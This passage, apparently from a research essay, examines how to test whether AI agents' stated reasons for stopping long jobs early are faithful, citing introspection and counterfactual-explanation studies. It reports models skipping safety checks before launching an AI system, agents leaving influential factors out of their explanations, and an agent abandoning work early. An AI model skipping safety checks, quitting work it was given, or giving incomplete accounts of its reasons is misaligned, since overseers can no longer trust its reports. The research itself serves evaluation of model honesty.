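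The published study closest to this table, Tafveez (2026), *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, concerns a decision to skip a check. Tafveez asked four models whether they wanted to inspect safety evidence before launching an AI system. Models earned 100 points for a successful launch, lost 150 for a failed one, and could lose up to 60 for inspecting. In cases where a model had declined to inspect, Tafveez changed one factor and recorded the new decision and whether the new explanation mentioned the change.

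When inspection became free, the models switched to inspecting in 91% to 100% of cases and mentioned the cost in nearly all of their explanations. But a model can acknowledge a change and still decide as before. When the stated probability of a problem rose to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the rise in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. OpenAI's o3 changed its decision in 9%.

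Tafveez compared each changed case with the original decision, not with an unchanged replay, so some models might have switched even without the change. Such switching can't explain much of the cost result, because o3 would then have switched more often when the probability rose. It is a bigger concern for a change in wording that presented the evidence as a named report instead of general background records. That change altered 48% to 80% of decisions, but Tafveez had selected the cases because the plainer wording had already led to less inspection in an earlier comparison, so regression to the mean could have inflated the result.

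### When the stops disappear

Suppose the larger budget reduces stopping from 60% to zero, and unchanged replays and placebo edits rule out the simpler errors. Then a shortage of tokens was necessary for these stops. The agent named a real cause, but it may not have had information about that cause, and the shortage may not have been the only cause.

A complete effect can also come from a feature of the change that the experimenter overlooked. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example from ordinary use. The model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and reported the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies. When the experimenters renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. This result alone doesn't show whether the meaning of the names misled the model or the original wording happened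 to trigger a mistake. The experimenters then tried "upper" and "lower", which also produced the error, and "multiplier" and "offset", which suppressed it. An experimenter who has eliminated early stops with one token budget should similarly test other changes that make tokens plentiful, such as an output format that uses fewer tokens.

A change that seems to alter only one factor can alter others too. When Tafveez raised the severity of the possible problem, the models switched to inspecting in 79% to 100% of cases. But the most severe version described bias against a protected group, while the milder ones described inaccuracy, so the kind of harm and the legal risk also changed. A model that gave severity as its reason could have been responding mainly to the legal risk.

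The model may also have guessed its reason correctly from common ideas about why models stop. If it cites a token shortage every time it stops during a long job, it will be right whenever a shortage is the cause. In those cases, the experiment would confirm the explanation without showing that the model had observed anything about itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that seemingly impressive self-reports don't always require access to a model's internal activity. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When they used labels that no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing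 the most common label.

A correct reason can also leave out a factor that matters just as much. In the task with 258 type errors, the experimenters added a sentence to the prompt about how they would grade the work. With all-or-nothing grading, 1 of 100 runs began a repair and checked it. With credit for each error fixed, 41 of 100 did, although none finished the job. The model mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs. The presence of a shortcut in the Goodhart Labs arithmetic task may have been another unmentioned factor.

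Suppose the walker agent's stated reason for stopping is that there were too many forms, and halving the number keeps it working. Telling it that a partly completed order still helps the patient might have kept it working too. The stated reason would be correct, but a developer who relied on it could overlook a much easier remedy.

### Comparing the agent with an outside guesser

The experimenter can test whether the agent knows more about its stops than an observer does by having a second model guess the cause. The second model reads the transcript up to the stop, without the agent's closing message, and names the factor it thinks would have kept the agent working if changed. The experimenter then replays the run with each suggested change to see whether the agent or the second model chose better. The test should be run both with and without showing the second model the agent's reasoning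 trace, since a trace that mentions tokens would give away the agent's answer.

In an invented example, the agent names the right factor for 62 of 100 stops and the outsider for 58. The agent alone is right about 14 stops, and the outsider alone about 10. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the agent may have no advantage. If it has none, its stated reasons are still useful, but no more so than the outsider's guesses.

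The experimenter should include a fresh copy of the agent's own model among the guessers. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models estimated the sampling temperature at which they had just written a sentence, and then a fresh copy of the same model and different models estimated it from the prompt and the sentence alone. If only the model that wrote the sentence does well, it may have access to something that isn't in the text. If a fresh copy does equally well, general knowledge of how that model behaves is probably enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models.

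*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the best evidence that a model's own explanations have an advantage. The experimenters gave predictors either a model's own explanation of an answer or one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. Both kinds helped the predictors judge what the first model would do in similar cases. Depending on the model family, models' own explanations achieved 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, while explanations from other families achieved 28% to 33%. The advantage was between 1.7 and 4.3 points in every family, including one whose models produced no reasoning trace to draw on. This advantage appears to be real, but explanations from other families provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

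Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a test closer to the one proposed here. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One version of each model was trained on data about itself, and another on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In other tests, trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript.

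*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment that points the other way, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. None of these studies asked models why they had stopped a long job early, so that comparison still has to be made.

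The clearest test would use a cause that no outsider could guess from common knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models then reported those weights accurately. An experimenter could train an agent to stop more often for some arbitrary reason, such as when the supplier's name begins with a vowel, without training it to explain its stops. If the agent named the supplier's initial as its reason and outsiders who saw one transcript did not, it would have information about itself that they lacked. As with the trained weights, though, that information might cover only its tendency to stop for such suppliers, not what made it stop this time.
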